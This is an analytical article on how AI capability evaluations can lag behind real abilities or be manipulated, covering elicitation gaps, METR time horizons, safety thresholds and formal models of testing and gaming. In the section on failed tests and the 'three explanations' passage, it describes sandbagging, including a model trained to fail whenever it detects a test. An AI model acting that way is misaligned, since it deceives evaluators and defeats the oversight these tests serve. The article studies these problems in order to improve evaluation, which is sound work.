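# Measurement lag and strategic manipulation in evaluating AI model capabilities

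## What capability tests measure and why their results can mislead

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. It might consist of mathematics problems, a programming job, or an attempt to break into a computer that the testers have set up as a target. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. Customers look at the results when they choose a product. Many companies also have safety rules that depend on the results, with stronger protections promised once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

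Capability test results can come late, and developers can manipulate them. Measurement lag is the time between a model gaining a capability and the people who must act learning of it from an evaluation. Strategic manipulation means shaping a result to serve one's own interest through the choice of tests, the effort put into them, or the reporting, with or without false statements. Either problem can produce the same low score, so outsiders have trouble telling them apart.

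In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) break the usual safety test into four steps. Evaluators first list the ways a model could cause harm, then design proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful acts. Next, they try to get the model to do those tasks, and much of the trouble arises at this step. If the model can do them, the result triggers some action, such as holding back the release.

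### Elicitation and scaffolds

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A language model on its own only produces text, so for longer tasks testers put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit METR, describes a typical testing routine. METR's staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, with limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Afterwards they check whether the model cheated and whether its token budget was big enough.

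All of these choices can change the score, sometimes by a lot. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out is called the elicitation gap, and in this case it was at least 95 percentage points.

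### Time horizons and the ECI

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, and two measures try to put models on a common scale. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. For most of its tasks METR hires skilled professionals and times them, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The fitted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

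p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since p equals one half when *t* equals *h*.

People often misread this number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can also fail at many two-hour tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are cleaner than real work.

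The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI fits to scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, of which it currently uses 41. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that took several of them, and a model earns a higher ECI by doing well on the harder ones. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

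The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) exists because benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Combining many benchmarks gets around this problem, but it cannot correct bad scores in the underlying data, and a high ECI does not guarantee that a model is useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two models with the highest ECI scores.

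### How a score becomes a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified the safeguards for the Critical level. Anthropic's policy has its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

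OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study. Company leadership has the final say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies used wording like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which gives them wide discretion over how to respond to a test result. That discretion matters more now that California requires large developers to publish such policies and can fine them for violations.

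On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of testing it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but a perfect score cannot show how much further the ability goes, and the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also pointed the model at a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company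 released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

### Why a failed test proves so little

Completing a task proves that a model can do it, as long as the success is genuine. A model that memorized the answers or tampered with the scoring has not shown that it can do the task.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have failed because the scaffold was poorly built, the token budget ran out, the task was broken, or the model gave a safety refusal that a determined attacker would get around. It may also have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, whether unprompted or because its developer arranged it.

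Let *E* be the ability that a test drew out, and *A* the ability that the best possible elicitation would draw out. Then *A = E + g*, where *g* is the remaining elicitation gap and cannot be negative. To show that a model is below a threshold *T*, evaluators have to show that *E + g* is below *T*, not just *E*. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all of a model's ability.

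OpenAI concedes in its framework that any one-time elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replies that upper bounds are the whole point of these tests. That seems right, because a decision to release a model without extra safeguards rests on a claim about what the model *cannot* do, and a lower bound does not support such a claim.

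Evaluators can partly solve this problem for misuse by people, because they only need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, even if they miss the model's true limit. OpenAI's testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best scaffolds available. If they still fail, an attacker with ordinary access will probably fail too, at least until someone invents a better scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current evaluations fall short of it. Evaluators also lose their advantage if somebody steals the model. And being better than attackers doesn't protect against a model that acts on its own and uses abilities its testers never found.

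### Four delays

Measurement lag accumulates while evaluators build a hard enough test, elicit a model's full performance on it, and run it and publish the results. The people who receive the results then need more time to act on them, but that delay is not part of the measurement lag.

Evaluators are racing to build tests that are hard enough for new models. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but its February progress report (METR, 2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Estimates became very imprecise as a result. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An update with far longer tasks followed in November (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated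 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still concluded that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Elicitation has no natural end, since someone may find a better scaffold after a model's release. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, and it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public. For some models, it publishes one much later or not at all. With Astra, OpenAI saved time by tightening its controls on August 7, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, instead of waiting for confirmation.

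An invented example shows how the delays add up. Suppose a developer is training a model called M.

| Date | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | M becomes able to break into a typical company network unaided. Existing tests are too easy to reveal it. | |
| May 1 | Evaluators finish a harder test with ten tasks. On the first try M completes one. | 61 days to build the test |
| June 5 | With a better scaffold and a bigger budget, M completes eight. | 35 days to elicit |
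| June 26 | After repeat runs and checks, the evaluators publish. | 21 days to run and publish |
| July 24 | The developer has new safeguards in place. | 28 days to act |

The people who must act receive the result after 117 days, and the safeguards are in place after 145. If the developer had released M on June 1, based on the early result, attackers would have had M for 53 days without those safeguards.

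### What developers gain from high scores and from low ones

Nobody in that example behaved badly, but developers have a stake in the results, and their incentives conflict. One is that high scores help sell a model. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that striking capability results benefit developers, and that developers can boost these results through the access they give evaluators and through what they feature in system cards, the documents that accompany a release.

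Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities save developers money and time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow its releases and that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet them.

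A developer can have both incentives for a single skill. A model that is good at finding bugs in code is likely to be good at finding flaws to attack, so its developer would like a high score on the programming benchmark and a low one on the hacking test. However, Leicht notes that frightening results also advertise a model's power, so a high hacking score can benefit the developer too. OpenAI's finding about Astra brought burdensome obligations, but it also publicized how good the model was.

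In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a measure loses its value once people use it as a target. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, applies this idea to AI tests. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that the training data had accidentally included several standard benchmarks. After such a leak, a higher score may reflect familiarity with the questions. Held-out tests, whose questions evaluators keep from developers, guard against leaks, but developers can still train for a test's general style. Goodhart's observation also applies to thresholds, where the temptation is to aim for a score just below the cutoff.

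### One score, three explanations

Go back to M, and suppose that the developer publishes the result from May 1: one task out of ten.

The low score could be an honest error, if the engineers used a standard scaffold, got one in ten, and believed the result. It could be selective but truthful reporting, if they also got eight in ten with a better scaffold but published only the earlier run, accurately described. Stopping work on elicitation as soon as the score looked comfortably low would also be selective reporting. Or it could be deception, if the developer knowingly makes the false claim that one in ten was the best it could get, or trains M to fail whenever it detects the test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test ended.

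Strategic manipulation includes selection and deception but not honest error. The published number is the same in all three cases, so readers cannot tell from it which one occurred. An outside retest in which M completed eight tasks would prove that there was an elicitation gap, but not why. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as logs of unpublished runs, internal messages, or a comparison of the effort the company put into different tests. Even then, unequal effort is ambiguous, because a company that puts ten engineers on its coding scores and one on its hacking tests may simply have staffed the work that brings in revenue.

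## What formal models say about late detection and gaming

In a formal model, the researcher sets an AI system's true ability and can then calculate how far a test falls short and how long the error lasts. Evaluators of real systems never know the true ability, so they cannot check their results this way. But every answer from a formal model follows from its assumptions. Some of the assumptions below are doubtful, and a couple of the results look clear-cut mainly because of what the researchers left out.

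### Turning an underestimate into a delay

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every *D* months. If it starts at h₀, then after *t* months it has reached

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Now suppose evaluators test the newest system and report a horizon that is too short. The best systems really did have that shorter horizon at some earlier date, and the lag is the time that has passed since then. Solving for it gives

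lag = D × log2(true horizon / measured horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings the evaluators missed, and multiplying it by *D* converts it to months. If the true horizon is 8 hours, the evaluators measure 4 hours, and *D* is 4 months, they have missed one doubling and are 4 months behind.

The same formula gives the delay in noticing that systems have crossed a capability threshold, as long as evaluators underestimate each new system by the same factor. If they always report half the true horizon, their estimate reaches any threshold one doubling time late.

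In January 2026 METR estimated *D*, the doubling time of the horizon, at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure fits recent systems best, though it comes from the shortest stretch of data.

| True horizon ÷ measured horizon | Lag if D = 89 days | Lag if D = 131 days | Lag if D = 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 52 days | 77 days | 115 days |
| 2 | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
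| 4 | 178 days | 262 days | 392 days |
| 10 | 296 days | 435 days | 651 days |

Faster progress shortens the lag that a given error produces, but when the delay is a fixed number of days, it makes the result more outdated. In the invented example of model M, the evaluators' result arrived after 117 days. In that time, the best systems' horizon would grow 1.9-fold if it doubled every 131 days and 2.5-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

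All of this assumes steady growth, which may not hold. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests. The finding covers only one company, but if the whole field sped up that much, *D* would halve, and a twofold underestimate would mean a lag of about 45 to 65 days.

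A bigger problem is that recent horizon estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 324 days of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the central estimate literally.

The human task times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that *D* changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error scaled all horizons equally, it would cancel out of the lag formula, but it would still affect when models cross a threshold set in hours. With an 89-day doubling time, a factor of 2.3 would move that date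 by 107 days.

Doublings also vary in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, modeling a task's difficulty for an AI system as a flexible curve instead of a straight line in the logarithm of the time humans take. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the lag formula counts each as 3.3 doublings. Elsewhere the curve is close to straight, so this mostly affects lags for systems of GPT-4's generation. Whether it stays straight for tasks longer than those in METR's suite is unknown.

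### A testing budget that runs short

The lag formula takes the underestimate as given. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated one way it could arise, in which the hardest tasks exceed the evaluators' budget. Only the evaluators make choices in this simulation. They choose which tasks to run within their budget and how to turn the results into an estimate, while the AI systems improve on a preset schedule.

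Bova began with data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's original time-horizon study. The slopes of METR's logistic success curves varied a lot between AI systems, but Bova set them all to the average for simplicity. He then projected ability at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030, with the horizon doubling about every seven months.

Next came the cost of running the tasks. Bova measured difficulty *x* as the base-2 logarithm of the seconds a task takes a person, so each extra unit doubles the human time. Relative to a task at x = 0, the cost is

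c(x) = 2^(x/d)

where *d* is the number of units of difficulty that doubles the cost. In the data *d* was about 1, so a task that takes people twice as long costs about twice as much to run.

A "gold standard" evaluation, in Bova's terms, covers every difficulty from tasks that the AI system completes 90% of the time up to tasks that it completes 10% of the time. Call the ends of this window *b* and *u*. With *r* tasks per unit of difficulty, the whole evaluation costs

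C = r × d × (2^(u/d) − 2^(b/d)) / ln 2

Evaluators with a smaller budget *R* drop the hardest tasks first. The bottom of the window stays where it was, and the new top is

u_new = d × log2(R × ln 2 / (r × d) + 2^(b/d))

If *d* is 1 and the window runs from x = 16 (about 18 hours of human time) to x = 24 (about 194 days), the formula simplifies to log2(s × 2^24 + (1 − s) × 2^16), where *s* is the share of the full evaluation that the evaluators can pay for. With a tenth of the full budget, the result is log2(1,736,704), or about 20.7, so the evaluators lose 3.3 of the window's 8 doublings.

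| Share of full budget | Hardest task left (x) | Human time for that task | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.0 | 194 days | 0 |
| 50% | 23.0 | 97 days | 1.0 |
| 10% | 20.7 | 20 days | 3.3 |
| 1% | 17.8 | 2.7 days | 6.2 |

Half of the money goes on the hardest doubling alone, which is why a 90% cut leaves more than half of the window intact.

Bova set the capability threshold at 2^20 seconds, which is about 291 hours, or more than seven 40-hour work weeks. This is far above the 16 hours at which METR's measurements became unreliable in May. With less than about 6% of the full budget, the window in this example would contain no task as long as the threshold.

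### Why one estimate came late and the other did not

In each run of the simulation, Bova drew tasks at random from the shortened window and used the AI system's curve to simulate whether it succeeded or failed at each one. He then compared two ways of interpreting the results. The first was METR's method of fitting a logistic curve. The second, which he calls "business as usual", was a weighted score that multiplied the success rate at each level of difficulty by a weight for that level and added up the results. This imitates a benchmark where success on harder tasks counts as more alarming.

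The logistic method worked well even with large budget cuts, and its detections rose sharply just as the AI systems crossed the threshold. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing late and became more likely to miss it for the entire period.

A smaller invented example shows why. A test has one task at each whole difficulty level from x = 16 to x = 24, and an AI system's true horizon is exactly at the threshold, x = 20. The system's success rate falls from 90% on the easiest task to 50% at the threshold and 10% on the hardest. If each task's weight equals its difficulty, the system's expected score is 83.5, and the evaluators use this as their alarm level.

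Then the budget falls to a tenth, and only the tasks from 16 to 20 remain. The system is just as capable as before, but it now scores 64.2 because it can no longer earn points on the dropped tasks, so the alarm does not go off. To reach 83.5 on the remaining five tasks, a system would need a horizon of about x = 23.2, which is 3.2 doublings past the threshold. At Bova's seven-month doubling time, that is a delay of about 22 months.

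The logistic method depends less on the missing tasks. On the five tasks that remain, the success rate still falls from 90% to 50%, and a curve fitted to those points crosses 50% in the right place. With even fewer tasks, the method can extrapolate. The evaluators could also correct the weighted score by lowering the alarm level when they dropped the tasks, but only if they knew the change was needed.

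Bova sensibly recommends that evaluators adopt the logistic method more widely, but the simulation favors that method because the simulated AI systems succeed and fail according to the kind of curve it fits. Extrapolation is safe in the simulation because the curve is guaranteed to continue. Real slopes vary, as Bova himself found, and the logistic method produced the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 when it was applied to a nearly saturated suite.

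The most serious omission is elicitation bias. Every simulated system performs at its full ability on every attempt, so a poor scaffold never lowers its results. If bad elicitation halved the measured horizon, the logistic method would estimate the halved horizon, and the warning would come one doubling time late even with an unlimited budget. Bova suggests adding the relation between elicitation bias and research time to the model. The model also counts only the cost of running AI systems on tasks, not staff or research time. This matters most for long tasks, which are expensive to build and to time people on. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite.

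Some of the crossings that the weighted score "never" detected may have happened too late in the simulation to be detected. If the horizon starts at about one hour in early 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches 291 hours near the end of 2029, shortly before the simulation stops.

### Tests as lower bounds

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a more abstract model. It represents the danger of AI systems as a single number, *y*, that rises over time. Evaluators choose how much testing to do at each level of danger and report the most dangerous thing they have seen a system do. The model rules out false alarms, so their report is always a lower bound on the true danger.

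How good the bound is depends on the sensitivity of the tests at each level, r(y). The chance that the tests have detected a crossing of threshold *y\**, once the true danger has reached *y*, is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from *y\** to *y*

This expression includes only tests above the threshold. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance is 1 − e^(−k(y − y\*)), and the evaluators' estimate ends up trailing the true value by about 1/k on average.

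In the paper's example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other (*k* values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results). On average, evaluators using the more sensitive tests notice 0.5 steps after danger crosses the threshold, while those using the less sensitive tests notice after 1.5 steps and miss the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time.

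Then the researchers cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, to model a case where nobody has the resources to build tests for more dangerous systems. The set that was strong below that level still misses only about 10% of crossings, but the weaker set now misses 40%. The weaker set's average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only crossings that the evaluators eventually noticed, and the slow detections have become misses. Bova's 2025 simulation defines lag the same way, so a short lag from either model means little without the miss rate.

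Moving the threshold above the point where testing drops off raises the chance of a miss to more than 80%. If evaluators concentrate on the highest levels and neglect those just above the threshold, they notice the crossing about one step later and know little beforehand about how danger is building. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting resources between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

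No developer in this model manipulates anything, but a company that wants to stay below a threshold on paper could decline to build tests above it. Every result it published would be true, but a miss would become more likely. Bova and colleagues list related problems that they do not simulate, including companies that report risks only after applying safeguards, and staff who face a deadline and put their effort into explaining a warning away.

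The sensitivities are made up for illustration, and the researchers admit that real ones would be hard to estimate. A worse weakness is that the formula multiplies the chances of a miss as if each period of testing were independent. Real tests often share a scaffold, a token budget and a team. If the scaffold is bad, all of the tests can fail together, and adding more of them will help far less than the formula suggests.

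### Developers who train for the test

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models a developer who wants a high score and an evaluator who wants AI systems to be good at everything society cares about. The evaluator knows only some of the relevant tasks. The developer may know of others, such as those in its own private benchmarks.

The evaluator first announces how it will score systems and choose tasks. The developer then decides what kind of system to build. Finally, the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. Society's benefit is the system's performance on *all* tasks, weighted by each task's importance.

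If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer builds the best system for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome for society as long as some relevant task is missing from it. They do this by adding a task that is not on the list, on which a different system would have done far better. The developer has no reason to build that system. This problem can arise without leaked questions, because a developer who knows that the test covers programming will put its effort into programming even if every question is new.

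The evaluators respond by keeping the list of tasks secret and drawing one at random. Suppose an evaluator has tests of programming and mathematics, but society also cares about medical advice and Swahili. A developer that sees the list will train only for the first two. If it can't see the list and has its own medical and Swahili tests, it may suspect that the evaluator has them too and train for all four, which improves its model's medical advice even though the evaluator has no medical test.

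This works only because the developer overestimates the evaluator. If it guesses correctly that the evaluator has nothing beyond programming and mathematics, secrecy does nothing for the other two. Truong and colleagues express this dependence as a bound:

society's loss ≤ 4 × B × TV

*B* is the largest difference in performance between any two possible systems on any task. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the developer's beliefs about the test differ from what society cares about. When the two match exactly, the loss is zero.

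The bound is quite loose. Society's loss can never exceed *B*, so the theorem adds no guarantee once TV passes 0.25. TV can easily exceed that level. If all four tasks matter equally, but the developer expects programming and mathematics 40% of the time each and the other two 10% each, TV is 0.3.

Testing on a single random task also makes for a terrible leaderboard, since luck decides so much of the score. Drawing *k* tasks instead cuts the variance of the score to roughly 1/k of what it was. But the developer sees which tasks come up, and over repeated rounds it learns what the evaluator has. Truong and colleagues bound the loss after *t* rounds, for a developer who started with the right beliefs, by

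4 × B × kt / (kt + N)

where *N* is the number of tasks in the world. With 400 tasks, the guarantee becomes empty once the developer has seen more than 133. That takes five rounds if the evaluator reveals 32 tasks each time, and 134 rounds if it reveals one.

So secrecy gives the evaluator time, which it has to use to find out what its tests are missing. It can learn this from user complaints about failures that no benchmark predicted and from systematic audits of coverage. If the evaluator corrects the mix of tasks at a rate *ρ* per round, the developer's old observations become outdated and the loss can shrink again. Faster correction also lets the evaluator reveal more. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 between task scores, the paper's formula for the best *k* gives 3 or 4 tasks per round. This number is only a rough guide, because the formula adds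 the noise to the misalignment as though one unit of each were equally bad.

Truong and colleagues also ran simulations with tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic questions. They fitted a model with eight underlying skills to the answers of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions, and let the evaluator see only tasks that needed four of those skills. Each developer had a fixed amount of capacity to divide among the eight. When developers knew about most of the skills and could practise on enough tasks, randomised testing led them close to the best possible system for society. Publishing the tasks did not have this effect, no matter how many the evaluator published. Over 200 repeated rounds, the worst results came from revealing a lot and correcting slowly, which the researchers say many benchmarks do by default. Stanford's HELM, a large public evaluation project,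 for example, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

The model's weakest assumption is about developers' beliefs, which nobody can measure and which may be too accurate for the assumption to hold if the developer is well informed. The model also covers only one of developers' two incentives, since its developer always wants a high score and gets it by actually improving the system. Truong and colleagues suggest that randomised tests are particularly relevant to AI safety, but their theorems do not cover a company that wants a *low* score on a hacking test. Private tests also make the evaluator hard for outsiders to audit, because the questions are secret.

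### When private tests make the score worse

Secrecy has a less consistent benefit in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026), a simulation that Truong also co-wrote. It models a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Every month for 40 months, developers split their budgets between research, safety and product work. Consumers choose a developer partly by its benchmark scores, funders follow the scores too, and the money pays for the next round of development. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules did in others.

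In the model, each AI system has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work, which the system carries out on its own over many steps. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities, plus some noise. Each consumer group's satisfaction is also a weighted sum, with weights that reflect the group's needs. The study tracked the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs the benchmark matched most closely.

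When the evaluator switched all 13 benchmarks from public to private, the gap shrank on ten of them in the runs with language models. On the other three (Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning), it widened in every run. In the fixed-rule runs, the gap moved in the same direction as in the language-model runs on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

The private version of a test weights abilities slightly differently from the public version. Clinical Reasoning mostly measures knowledge, which has a weight of 0.65. The benchmarks as a group reward reasoning more than knowledge, so developers have improved their systems' reasoning. The private version shifts some weight from knowledge to reasoning. If a system scores 0.7 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge, and the private test shifts 0.1 of the weight, the system's score rises by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02, but doctors using it notice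 no difference.

To check this explanation, the researchers made the tests private but kept the public weights. The consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in between 40% and 70% of runs. They also scored the systems' abilities at the end of the runs under both sets of weights, which reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. Using abilities from the start of the runs gave the wrong direction on three benchmarks, so the effect depends on what developers learned to prioritise during the runs.

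This result seems to contradict *Strategic Evaluation* only because the two papers study different effects. Truong and colleagues study whether secrecy changes what developers train for. In the fixed-rule runs of the ecosystem simulation, secrecy hardly changed this, since the scoring weights alone produced 93% to 96% of the shift in the gap. The simulation is better evidence about how a private test can measure the wrong thing than about whether secrecy deters gaming.

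The simulation's weakest assumption is the difference in weights, because Dave and colleagues chose by hand which abilities gain or lose credit in each private test. They base the overall size of the difference on real benchmark data, but do not test whether any real private benchmark shifts credit this way. The results also depend on other choices. When they included a benchmark of specialist expertise from the beginning, Clinical and Legal Reasoning no longer widened in any fixed-rule run. When they measured satisfaction only among consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed sides. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and it can support little more than that. They also leave out developers' internal tests of dangerous capabilities.

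## Experiments that test the same model in different ways

Researchers can measure an elicitation gap by testing one model under two sets of conditions and comparing the scores. The difference is a minimum estimate of the gap, since a third set of conditions might produce a higher score.

Some of the largest gaps come from hacking exercises in 2024. Google's Project Naptime, which produced GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows, gave the model tools that a human researcher would use, including a debugger. Later that year, the nonprofit Palisade Research solved 95% of a set of high-school-level exercises using ordinary prompts, standard tools and repeated attempts, as reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. Earlier teams had solved 29% and 72%. The teams did not all use the same model, so better elicitation accounts for only part of the rise.

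### Swapping the scaffold

A new scaffold doesn't always help. Skeptics of METR's time horizons have asked whether models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, than in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. In February, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the tasks in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step.

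Neither specialized scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, came out ahead. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to test how stable the ranking was, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The transcripts suggest some reasons. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run unsupervised.

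METR concedes that its setup of the two products was rough and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in Codex, though it doubts the time horizon would more than double. A doubling would still be a large difference, equal to 89 days of progress on METR's recent trend.

The most likely reason this result differs from Project Naptime's is that a scaffold matters most when it gives the model something it lacked. GPT-4 Turbo gained a debugger, while Opus 4.5 switched between two competent agent loops. Small scoring faults can matter too. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and it had to rescore those runs.

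### Raising the token budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiment on budgets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, all in the same simple scaffold. Each model ran five times per task in each of two conditions, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarized its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

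The researchers then compared the score at the largest budget with the score at the budget published tests typically use. The fourth column below shows each gain in score divided by the number of tenfold increases in budget, log10(largest ÷ typical), because the budget grew far more for some benchmarks than for others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget → largest tried (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the largest budget |
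|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.67 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.26 | 9.2 | All six |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5M | 11.87 | 6.3 | Two with feedback, one without |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16M → 30M | 0.27 | 1.0 | Four, some in only one condition |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10M | 0.32 | 0.1 | None |

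TerminalBench scores rose by almost nothing in points, but the budget rose by only 37%, so the improvement relative to budget was nearly as steep as on FrontierMath. The choice of starting budget can therefore make the same data look very different. McFadyen and colleagues start from the top of the range of published budgets and conclude that the two software benchmarks have little headroom. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks.

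The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems. It amounts to less than one and a half problems and varied widely between models. The researchers also count a model as still improving if its score is rising by one point per tenfold increase in the budget, which is a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling.

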